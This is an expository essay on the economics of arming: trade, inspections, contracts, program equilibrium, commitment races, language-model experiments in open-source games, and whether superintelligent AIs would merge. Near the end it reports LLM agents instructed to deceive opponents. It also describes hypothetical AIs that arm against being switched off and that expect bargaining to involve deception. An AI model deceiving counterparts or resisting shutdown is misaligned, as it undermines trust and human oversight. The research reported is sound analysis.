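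In this model, two equal countries can remain at peace without arms only if trade at least doubles their consumption. A country that built one gun against an unarmed rival could claim the whole pool of resources in negotiations. This would double its resources but end trade, because its rival would have nothing left to make goods with. Taking everything is therefore unattractive only if trade is worth at least as much as the rival's resources, and few countries can gain that much from trade with a single rival.

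Countries must also be fairly equal to stay unarmed. If trade exactly doubles consumption, unarmed peace works only between exact equals. If trade would multiply the consumption of equal countries by 2.33, unarmed peace can work between unequal ones, but the poorer country needs at least 36 per cent of the total resources. With less, it would rather arm, because the pool it could claim is so much larger than what it has.

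Equality between rivals helps unarmed peace but can undermine armed peace. Equals have the most to gain from trading together, but they also arm the most heavily if they arm at all. The prospect of a terrible war makes peace more stable but does not by itself lead the countries to disarm, because each country's share of the pool still depends on its odds of winning.

The requirement that trade double consumption comes from the ratio form. If each side has some strength a before it buys any guns, equal countries can stay unarmed when a is at least θR. With R = 100, trade that raises consumption by 19 per cent lowers the strength each side needs from 100 to 80. Smaller gains from trade can therefore help rivals stay unarmed, provided that an unarmed country would still be hard to conquer.

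Armed peace remains an equilibrium even when unarmed peace is possible, because a country that expects its rival to arm will arm too. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that two countries that can talk to each other will choose the equilibrium they both prefer. In the last row of the table, that choice is worth 67 units per period to each country.

### Trade with everyone else

Trade can also increase arming, especially when rivals can sell what they are fighting over. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two countries that use guns to divide contested land and then produce butter from land and labour. The countries can also trade at world prices, so the land's value to each depends on those prices, and a high price of land gives both a stronger reason to arm.

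Suppose that two countries each have 100 units of labour and contest 200 units of land, and that land and labour matter equally in production. Without international trade, a unit of land is worth 0.67 units of labour, and each country builds 33 guns and consumes 82 units of butter. If both can trade land at a world price of 1 unit of labour, each builds 50 guns and consumes only 75 units of butter. In this example, trade makes both countries better off if the world price is low enough that they buy land, but worse off if it is above the domestic price and less than about four times as high. Two countries that both claim an oil field could lose from trade in the same way if foreign buyers made the oil much more valuable.

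Trade with a neutral country can make armed peace more stable. In an extension by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, lower barriers to that trade lead both rivals to arm more, but the gains from trade outweigh the cost of the extra arms. This result assumes that a country that attacks its rival also loses its trade with the neutral country. If the attacker could keep trading during and after a war, attacking would be more attractive. The neutral country can therefore help to keep the peace by threatening sanctions.

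Rivals can also avoid arming by giving up trade with each other. In another example from Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two sides can produce butter only if both contribute, and each must arm to secure a share of it. Either can instead work alone on an inferior substitute, such as margarine, that nobody can seize. With 100 units of resources each and m = 1, producing butter leaves each side with 50 units, as in the guns-versus-butter model. If working alone yields the equivalent of 60 units, both sides do that and neither arms. Each is 10 units better off than if they had armed and made butter, but 40 units worse off than if they could make butter without fear of losing it.

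## What transparency changes and what it leaves alone

In most of these models, both rivals know the prize, the payoffs and how guns affect the odds. In the two-stage game, each also sees the other's guns before they negotiate. They still arm because each gains by doing so. Since the resulting loss comes from this incentive rather than from ignorance, better information alone will not remove it.

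Seeing a rival's guns sooner may not even help. When two equal sides contest a fixed prize of 200 with m = 1 and choose at the same time, each builds 50 guns. If side 2 can instead wait until it has seen side 1's guns, its best reply to G1 guns is to build √(200G1) − G1. Side 1's expected payoff is then also √(200G1) − G1, which is largest at 50 guns. Side 1 therefore builds 50 and side 2 replies with 50, the same numbers as when they chose at the same time.

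Complete information does not guarantee a settlement either, since the two sides may still fight to end the need to arm. *Why Go to Court?* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai, 2018) studies bargaining failure with complete information when the alternative is a trial. Suppose two farmers dispute a water right worth $100 a year for two years. Each year's talks cost each farmer $25 in lawyers' fees. A trial in the first year would cost each another $20 but decide the dispute for both years. Settling evenly each year leaves each farmer with $50 in total, while a trial with even odds is worth $55 to each on average, so both prefer the trial.

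### Four things a rival can see

Wolitzky's survey of imperfect information and conflict separates uncertainty about a rival's preferences and capabilities from uncertainty about its past actions and future intentions. For arming, it helps to distinguish four things a side might see about its rival: its arms, its capacity to build more, its goals, and its procedure for deciding what to do.

| What a side can see | Problem this eases | What remains |
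|---|---|---|
| Arms | The sides disagree about who would win | Guns still improve the terms of a deal |
| Capacity to build arms | A rival may arm by surprise | Much of the capacity also has civilian uses |
| Goals | Each fears ambitions that the other may not have, or bluffs about its resolve | Rivals may really want the same things |
| Decision procedure | Neither knows whether the other will keep its promises | A rival may change its procedure later |

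When one side can see its rival's capacity clearly, it gets earlier warning of a build-up. The rival can then assemble fewer guns before the first side reacts, so the first side needs fewer guns to deter the rival.

But capacity is hard to limit even when everyone can see it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the great powers tried to limit their air and land forces between the world wars. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended. British officials thought Germany would have potential soldiers as long as it had men of military age. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) calls this a dilemma for cooperation, because states want to limit the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones.

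Knowing a rival's goals helps two sides that fear each other for no good reason. It does much less for rivals who want the same territory, since they must still deter each other.

Seeing how a rival makes decisions could make its promises more reliable. A side could check that its rival would stay unarmed as long as the side itself did, as players can in games between programs that read one another's code. But if the rival can change how it decides after the inspection, its promise is no more reliable than before.

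### Arms that nobody can see

Hidden arms can make war more likely even between sides that start with no secrets. Suppose neither side in the $100 example can see the other's guns or prove that it has any of its own, so they either split the money evenly or fight.

When war costs each side $20, secrecy discourages arming. If neither side has guns, each gets $50. A side that secretly bought guns and attacked would expect only $45 after paying for the guns and the war, and hidden guns can't improve the terms of a deal, so it does better to stay unarmed. This peace lasts only while guns are impossible to show, because a side that could show them would get $65.

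If war costs each side only $10, a secret attack on an unarmed rival is worth $55. The only predictable choice that can now last is for both sides to arm and attack. Otherwise, a side would arm and attack if it knew its rival was unarmed, and would save the $10 cost of arms if it knew its rival was armed but peaceful. In the other equilibrium, each side is unarmed 24 per cent of the time, armed and willing to settle 36 per cent of the time, and armed and set on attack 40 per cent of the time. War breaks out 64 per cent of the time, and each side expects $36. If guns were visible, both sides would buy them, settle every time and keep $40 each.

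The sides in this example know everything about each other at the start and create the dangerous uncertainty by arming in secret. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note the well-known finding that open conflict is more likely when the sides hold different beliefs about their interaction.

A side may also have reason to hide its strength after it has armed. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong military strategy. If the opponent's mistake is worth more on the battlefield than the better terms a state could get by revealing its strength, the state will hide it, even at the risk of war.

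A weak side can also gain from doubt about whether it is armed. Suppose each side holds $50, war costs each $20, and A already has guns. Attacking leaves A with $55 if B is unarmed and $30 if B is armed. If A thinks there is more than a one in five chance that B is armed, it will not attack, so an unarmed B could save the price of guns by keeping inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman count Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 article on strategic ambiguity among the theories in which hidden arming undermines arms control.

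Interwar Britain may be a better example of deliberate ambiguity than the usual one, Iraq before 2003. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Saddam Hussein is conventionally said to have let others believe that he might have weapons of mass destruction in order to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing work by Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against it and none for it.

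Doubt about whether a state is arming may also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) finds that peace prevails if everyone can see a state's decision to invest in arms, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If the investment might go undetected, a state may be tempted to build its arsenal before its rivals notice, and rivals who expect this may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

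### When shared knowledge costs more

Rivals can also be uncertain about the value of the prize. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd 2003) studies two sides contesting a prize that is worth the same to both, though one or both may not know its value. In the ratio form with m = 1, they spend less in total when only one side knows the value than when both know or neither does.

Suppose an oil field is equally likely to be worth 320 or 80. If both sides have surveyed it, each builds 80 guns for a rich field and 20 for a poor one. If neither has surveyed it, each builds 50. If only side 1 has, side 1 builds 75 for a rich field and 15 for a poor one, while side 2 builds 45 in either case because it doesn't know the field's value.

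| Who knows the value | Average guns, side 1 | Average guns, side 2 | Average payoff, side 1 | Average payoff, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Side 1 only | 45 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Both sides | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If side 1 published its survey, the two sides together would waste 10 more units on guns. Side 2 would gain 5 units and side 1 would lose 15, so side 1 does not want to publish it.

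The uninformed side also wins more often, about 56 per cent of the time here, because its informed rival hardly contests a poor field. This part of the result depends on the form of the contest. In an all-pay auction, where the side that spends more wins for certain, *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) finds that both sides win equally often.

*Information in conflicts* concerns the value of the prize, so it is not a general case for secrecy about weapons. But *Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions*, a draft on a different problem, has a similar result. It finds that the combined loss from disagreement and from investments in bargaining position is smaller when information is noisy than when it is complete.

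### Arming first, in plain view

Although equal sides gain nothing from seeing each other's guns early, unequal sides can gain a great deal. Take the earlier contest over a prize of 200 in which side 1 wins 80 per cent of the time with equal guns. If the sides choose in turn, and the second sees what the first has built, the outcome depends on who goes first:

| Order of choice | Guns, side 1 | Guns, side 2 | Payoff, side 1 | Payoff, side 2 |
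|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 32 | 32 | 128 | 8 |
| Side 1 first | 50 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Side 2 first | 21.9 | 12.5 | 153.1 | 12.5 |

Both sides do best if the weaker one arms first, where the other can see. By building only 12.5 guns, it shows side 1 that a modest force will be enough, and total arms fall from 64 guns to about 34.

This restraint may depend on side 1 seeing side 2's guns perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose side 1 expects side 2 to build 12.5 guns, but its spies could report any number by mistake. If they report 45, side 1 will conclude that they are wrong, since it is sure that side 2 has built 12.5. It therefore builds 21.9 guns whatever they report. But then side 2 should build about 45, which raises its expected payoff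 from 12.5 to about 23. The only predictable choices that neither side would gain by changing are 32 guns each, the same as if neither could see the other's guns.

The weak point in the argument is side 1's certainty about what its rival will do. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result holds only if players never randomise. If the first player's choice varies a little, even an imperfect report is informative, so the second player has a reason to respond to it. They prove that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with this kind of randomising, and that when the noise is small, its outcome is close to the one that would occur if the first player's choice were observed perfectly.

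Laboratory evidence also suggests that small errors do little harm. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in the quality of the second player's information. The results among experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

The cost of observing a rival raises a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first player's move leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A second player who is sure what the first has done will not pay to check, so the first can do something else unnoticed. Real governments are rarely that sure about their rivals, which is presumably one reason they spend money on intelligence.

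### Inspections that help an attacker

Two rivals that want to stop arming could let each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that this rarely happens because inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn other things. A workable deal needs inspection that is thorough enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

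The $100 example can show how these requirements conflict. Suppose A and B agree to stay unarmed and split the money evenly, and A inspects B. If B secretly buys guns and A misses them, B gets $65. If A finds them, A arms too and B gets $40. B therefore keeps the agreement if A would catch B cheating at least 60 per cent of the time.

B can see A's new guns soon enough to match them before new talks, but too late to stop an attack. Without inspections, an attack by A would have a 75 per cent chance of success and be worth $45, less than the $50 A gets from the agreement. If A's chance of winning rises above 80 per cent, attacking is worth more to A than the agreement. Suppose that inspections of B thorough enough to catch all cheating would add 10 percentage points to A's chance of winning, and that weaker inspections would add proportionately less. B is then safe only if A catches at most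 50 per cent of cheating, but A needs to catch at least 60 per cent, so no level of inspection works, even though both sides would gain from a deal. If perfect inspection added only 5 points, any detection rate of at least 60 per cent would work.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing a rival could use in a war, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect inspection, a cheater does no better than it would without a deal, because its rival sees the new arms at once and responds as it would have anyway.

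This is consistent with the models in which rivals with no secrets arm, because the models differ in how quickly a side can respond. In the two-stage game, each side chooses its guns once, so it learns about its rival's guns too late to change its own. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can build only a little before the other reacts. They point out that Powell and Fearon treat arms as visible but allow each state to build a certain amount before its rival can respond, which has the same effect as limiting what the rival can see. Transparency can support a deal to stop arming, but only if the sides keep interacting and can see and answer a build-up before it matters.

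The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly good. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, so the treaties didn't need inspectors. Limits on air and land forces required inspections, which Britain refused. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain could not honour its promise of protection against Germany.

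In Iraq, inspectors had to search presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. This fits Coe's earlier account of the 2003 war, because inspections that could never reassure Washington would have made containment a permanent expense.

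Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to establish, because Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose at times in all these races, but nobody has estimated how much of the spending it caused.

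Better inspection methods can sometimes verify a ban without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. American negotiators later proposed regular access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

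Another possible solution is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report any cheating and keep everything else secret. Iraq's experience with the United Nations inspectors gave it good reason to doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

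## Whether rivals can contract not to arm

Even an inspector trusted by both sides could only report cheating, not make it unprofitable. The standard models of arming assume that nothing else can either, because no enforceable agreement covers the guns each side chooses before bargaining. Economists call such a choice non-contractible. The waste in an armed peace depends on this assumption.

### What an enforceable contract would do

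In the $100 example, each side gains $15 by buying guns, whatever the other does. Suppose that a court would enforce a single clause, under which a side that buys guns must pay $20 to a rival that has none. The payoffs become:

| | B buys no guns | B buys guns |
|---|---|---|
| A buys no guns | A $50, B $50 | A $45, B $45 |
| A buys guns | A $45, B $45 | A $40, B $40 |

Each side now does better without guns, whatever the other does. Neither buys any, so neither pays the fine, and each keeps $50 instead of $40. Any fine above $15 would also work. Under anarchy the clause has no effect, because a side that had bought guns would refuse to pay.

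The example is an instance of the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain at no cost, know who owns what and can enforce their agreements, they will reach an outcome that wastes nothing, whoever owned what at the start. Rivals in the two-stage game come close to this once their guns exist, but they have no secure rights to begin with. Robson and Skaperdas (2008) address this gap in the theorem in *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem*.

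A promise by one side may not be enough to prevent arming. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players who can each commit to payments on their own will still not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The original $100 game has the same structure. Later work has therefore studied contracts that take effect only once the players accept them.

Within a country, the state can enforce contracts not to arm. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that traditional, hierarchical rule tends to move conflict rather than end it. Rulers reduce fighting among their subjects but then confront each other with larger and better organised forces, and nobody above them can enforce a deal.

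### The hold-up problem

Firms face a related difficulty, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier could pay $60 for a machine that makes parts worth $100 to one customer and nothing to anyone else. Once the supplier has bought the machine, it cannot recover the $60, and the two bargain over the $100. If they split it equally, the supplier gets $50 and loses $10 overall. A supplier who expects this won't buy the machine, and the two forgo a joint gain of $40.

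Rivals who arm, like a supplier who buys a machine, pay for an investment before bargaining decides who benefits. This leads the supplier to invest too little, because the machine makes the deal more valuable but the customer takes half of the benefit. It leads both rivals to invest too much, because guns only improve their owner's terms.

A supplier and a customer can solve their problem by merging or by signing a contract before the supplier buys the machine. Rivals under anarchy have only weaker substitutes for a contract, such as the threat to resume an arms race.

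### Programs that read each other

Software might bind two sides without a court. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that the "programs" could also be company bylaws or government constitutions, as long as each side can inspect the other's.

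The guns-versus-butter model can illustrate how this would remove the need to arm. Each side has 100 units of resources, m is 1, and the sides divide the butter by their odds of winning unless their programs agree on something else. Both submit the following program:

*If the other program is the same as this one, build no guns and split the butter equally. Otherwise, build 50 guns.*

The programs match, so neither side arms and each gets 100 units of butter. If side 2 submits any other program, side 1 builds 50 guns. Side 2 would then get 41.7 units with 25 guns of its own, 50 with 50 guns and 33.3 with 100. Since 50 is the most it can get, side 2 loses at least half of its butter by departing from the shared program.

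In the ordinary game, each side chooses its guns taking its rival's number as fixed, but here a side that arms causes its rival to arm as well. Repeated play relies on a similar threat, but the punishment comes only after the cheater has gained for a year or conquered its rival.

The illustration assumes that each side's program controls everything that side could turn into guns, that both programs are in place before either side has built any, and that neither side may replace its program after reading the other's. A constitution meets these demanding conditions badly, since a government can amend, reinterpret or ignore it.

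Readable programs also leave the old outcome possible. If both sides submit "build 50 guns, whatever the other program is", neither can gain by submitting something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises is also a program equilibrium. The two sides must therefore still coordinate on the better equilibrium.

### Programs that need not match

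Matching code is a fragile basis for peace. If one side's programmer added a blank line, the two programs would no longer be the same and both would build 50 guns. A more tolerant program would ask what the other will do, however its author wrote it:

*Build no guns and split the butter equally if there is a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will do the same against this one. Otherwise, build 50 guns.*

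Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the equivalents of these programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate if k is large enough, even though each program waits for a proof about the other, which seems to leave both stuck.

The explanation comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs stay unarmed". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and stay unarmed, so the statement would be true. This meets the theorem's condition, though keeping the proof within k characters takes some extra work. A rival cannot trick such a program with a false proof, as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

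Proofs have practical limits. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that no general method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. If a side's program were peaceful but too complicated to analyse, its rival would still arm. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

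A program can also base its choice on a run of its rival's code. If both programs do this, each run starts another, and the process never ends. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by having a program occasionally cooperate without running its rival's code. Suppose a program does this one time in 100, building no guns. Otherwise it runs its rival's code with itself as the opponent, builds no guns if the rival builds none, and builds 50 if the rival builds any. Two such programs call each other about 100 times on average before one run ends the chain by building no guns. Every earlier run then builds none either. A rival that always builds guns can expect at most about 51 units of butter.

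The punishment has to be larger than the offence here. If the program only matched its rival's guns, a rival that always built half a gun would expect 100.5 units, slightly more than it would get from peace, because one time in 100 it would meet an unarmed side and, in the ratio form, take everything.

Rivals may see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues let programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma act on incomplete information about their opponents. With greater transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged in a simulated population where more successful programs spread. Information helps here because each program can respond to what it reads before anyone acts.

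### Who gets the butter

The programs in the illustration split the butter equally only because both contain that instruction. They could have contained another one. Suppose that both specify some unarmed division of the 200 units, and that each builds a certain number of guns if the other departs from it. The more guns a program threatens to build, the less its rival can get by refusing, and the more unequal the division can be:

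| Guns built if the other side departs | Most that side can then get | Smallest share the programs can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.6 | 83.6 of 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 of 200 |
| 75 | 30.1 | 30.1 of 200 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 17.2 of 200 |

In the last row, the rival puts all its resources into guns. The best reply is to build 41.4 guns, which gives an expected 17.2 units of butter. No threat can reduce a side's expected butter below that amount, so programs can sustain any unarmed division that gives each side more than 17.2 of the 200 units.

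Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. Lin and colleagues show that, in program games generally, programs can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The best-known folk theorem concerns repeated games, but readable programs produce the same wide range of equilibria in a game played only once.

A side can therefore do worse under such a contract than in an ordinary armed peace. Without programs, each side would build 50 guns and have 50 units. Programs can support a division of 180 to 20 with no waste, and the side with 20 would lose by departing from it. This adds 100 units to the total, but the side with 180 gets all of them, plus 30 that the other side would have had without programs.

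### Racing to commit first

If programs can sustain a division of 180 to 20, each side would like to be the first to insist on it. Suppose that a side can submit one of two programs. The demanding one stays unarmed only if it gets 180 units, and otherwise puts all its resources into guns. The yielding one accepts the demand, and splits equally with another yielding program. The payoffs are:

| | B yields | B demands 180 |
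|---|---|---|
| A yields | A 100, B 100 | A 20, B 180 |
| A demands 180 | A 180, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

A side that can visibly bind itself before its rival does gets 180, because the rival prefers 20 to nothing. If both bind themselves without seeing each other's choice, their programs turn everything into guns and leave no butter. Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

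Besides the two equilibria in which one side demands and the other yields, there is a third in which each side demands with a probability of 80 per cent. The demands then clash 64 per cent of the time, and each side expects 36 units, less than the 50 it would have had if neither could make commitments and both had armed.

Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races Problem*. Agents who choose by consequences may want to commit as early as possible, before thinking carefully about what they are committing to, and some of these commitments could be disastrous. Stopping to study a rival is risky because the rival may commit in the meantime.

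One reply is to make commitments conditional. A program could demand 180 but settle for an equal split if it found the same demand in the other program. Two such programs would get 100 each instead of nothing. But a conditional program facing one that demanded 180 regardless would still have to choose between giving in and fighting.

However, a side can give up little by refusing. If it faces a demand for 180, it gets 20 by yielding and 17.2 by building 41.4 guns. Refusing therefore loses it 2.8 units and leaves the demander with 41.4 units instead of 180. A rival that knew of this refusal before choosing its own arms program would do better to propose an equal split. But the refusal policy must be in place and visible before the rival commits, so the two sides also compete to establish one first.

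Sides may also make impossible demands because they misjudge each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies games in which a player can reveal private information on condition that the other's commitments meet certain requirements. It proves that, under suitable conditions, players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. A weakly armed state could show its arsenal only to a rival that had committed not to exploit what it saw, which would ease the problem that kept Saddam Hussein from admitting inspectors freely.

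Oesterheld's programs help with a different cause of failure. They let two sides that want the same deal reach it without identical code, so neither has to hurry to make its own version the standard. Neither approach removes the conflict in Chicken, where both sides can know everything about each other and still each want the 180.

### Language models with readable programs

Until recently, programs that read each other were mostly theoretical, because hand-written programs were poor at understanding unfamiliar code. Language models read code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time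 after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled all the other names too. Across the models, programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

An error rate of 12 per cent could matter a great deal for arms, because a side that mistakes a hostile program for a peaceful one may be conquered, and a side that mistakes a peaceful program for a hostile one arms needlessly.

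Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new programs could read each other's code as they played. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

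The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a simulated population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they first seem. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it could reward and punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The agents seem to have shifted towards this approach, since their programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as simple reciprocal strategies became dominant. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

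Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player reads another's strategy, then decides whether to split 60 units equally with that player or keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applied each of nine strategies against all nine, including the same strategy, making 81 decisions. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything scored 40.4. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of the decisions.

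The ranking depends on which nine strategies were in the pool, and the payoffs favoured generosity, since receiving one share was worth about as much as giving five. When two strategies both follow the rule "share if the other would share with me", both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. The judge chose sharing, but choosing taking would have fit the same instructions and produced a different winner, so part of the cooperation came from the judge rather than the strategies.

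Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write programs in response to an opponent's code, but they did not test rivals. In three of their games, both players received the same payoff, and the programs quickly found the best joint choice. In the fourth, a foraging task, two players had to collect every item together, and the results were unstable even though the players' interests were aligned.

Tewolde and colleagues ran the closest test of a contract, although it does not use readable programs. They had six models play four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. On their scale, 0 per cent is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100 per cent the payoff if everybody does.

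| What the models could use | Average payoff on the scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts for payments | 80% |

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A mediator resembles a readable program, because everyone knows in advance how it will act in every case. When the researchers simulated a population that kept shifting towards the more successful models, the last three averages all rose above 99 per cent. Mutual refusal to cooperate remained an equilibrium, but the models often avoided it when they could bind one another.

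None of these experiments let the players arm. Players needed no preparation to refuse cooperation, and they could not build up a stronger position before writing a program or voting on a contract. The experimenters' software also ran every program as written and carried out every payment, providing the enforcement that rivals under anarchy lack. The results are therefore evidence that language models will often use an enforceable commitment when someone supplies one. The experiments could not test whether two armed rivals could build an enforcement mechanism themselves and trust it to control all their weapons.

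## Whether superintelligent rivals would arm before merging

Some writers think superintelligent AIs could do without an enforcer by merging into a single agent, because no separate rival would remain to break the deal. If they merged as soon as they met, they might also avoid the arming that human rivals do before they settle.

### The case for merging at once

Scott Alexander gives several reasons why his paperclip AI and thumbtack AI would rather merge than fight. Only one concerns arming, which is that each AI would have to spend resources on a military buildup instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The others concern the war itself. Each AI would risk losing everything, the winner might end up weak enough for a third party to destroy it, and a desperate loser might ruin what they were fighting over, perhaps by destroying the universe. And if both AIs could predict who would win, there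 would be little point in fighting.

Alexander published the essay on 1 April, which gives him plausible deniability, according to *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of commentary on the personal wiki Issawiki. But LessWrong users have debated the idea seriously, for example in the 2017 comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*.

One commenter accepts that war would be irrational for superintelligences but thinks they might still need an arms race. Suppose AI A is benevolent and suspects that AI B only wants paperclips. A might visibly spend resources protecting its power supply, so that B would need a lot of resources to switch A off. B might then do the same. The reply is that the two would merge at once, whatever their goals, because neither benefits from waste. If war would destroy 40 units of resources, A would do better to merge and let 20 units go to paperclips.

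The sceptic objects that such a deal rewards B for being hard to fight, so B would invest in weapons and defences. The reply is that "the paperclipper doesn't need to invest anything". Instead of arming, the AIs would work out how much each would lose in a hypothetical arms race and war, and set the terms accordingly. If B had a button that could destroy half of what A values, the merged AI would give paperclips more weight.

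Suppose the AIs have 200 units to divide and each would get 50 if talks failed. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each gets 100. If B has a button that would reduce A's 50 to 25, the same rule gives A 87.5 and B 112.5. Nothing is wasted if B already has the button. But if B would have to build it, B has a reason to spend up to 12.5 units doing so, unless the deal gives it the same credit for a button it could have built.

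The sceptic then asks whether the AIs would meet before the race began, and whether they would overstate their bargaining power. The defender concedes that bargaining between AIs is very hard and would probably involve deception, but maintains that AIs should be able to reach a deal that benefits both. But in this exchange, "sufficiently rational" agents are assumed to be able to commit themselves. That makes the claim partly true by definition, and leaves open whether two actual AIs would be rational in this sense or could recognise this rationality in each other.

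### What the argument assumes

The claim that superintelligent rivals would not arm rests on four premises:

1. The AIs meet before either has spent anything on arms.
2. They agree on how an arms race and a war between them would have gone.
3. Each can bind itself to the deal and verify that the other has done the same.
4. The deal gives each AI credit for the arms it would have built, and none for the arms it has.

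If all four conditions hold, weapons use up resources and bring their owner no benefit, so neither AI builds any. They may still find other ways to compete.

### Arms that exist before the meeting

Alexander's AIs come from different galaxies, so they could not have made a deal before they met. Issawiki also questions his assumption that a single superintelligence gains control of each universe, since several AIs might compete without any of them gaining control. An AI may therefore arrive with weapons it built against rivals at home.

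Even an AI with no enemies at home has some reason to arm against strangers. Suppose two AIs would divide a fixed prize of 200 by the split-the-surplus rule, with m = 1 and φ = 0.5. If they were certain to meet, each would build 25 guns. If each thought it had a one in ten chance of meeting an equal, and that it could not build more guns after they met, each would build 2.5. They could not agree beforehand to stay unarmed, because they would not yet have met.

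The weapons an AI already has also limit the deals it will accept. An armed AI facing an unarmed one would have little reason to accept half the prize if more than half would survive a war, even if both agreed that an arms race would have ended in a tie. Alexander's desperate loser would make an even split more attractive to the armed AI. If the loser could destroy 90 per cent of the prize, fighting would be worth only 20 of the 200 units to the armed AI, so it would accept 100.

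Third parties complicate merging even if everyone starts unarmed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the ratio form extends easily to more than two sides. Suppose three equal AIs contest a fixed prize of 300 and divide it in proportion to their guns, with m = 1. Each builds 67 guns and nets 33 units. If two of them merge, the merged AI and the outsider each build 75 guns and net 75 units. Each original partner's share is then 37.5 units, only slightly more than before, while the outsider's payoff more than doubles.

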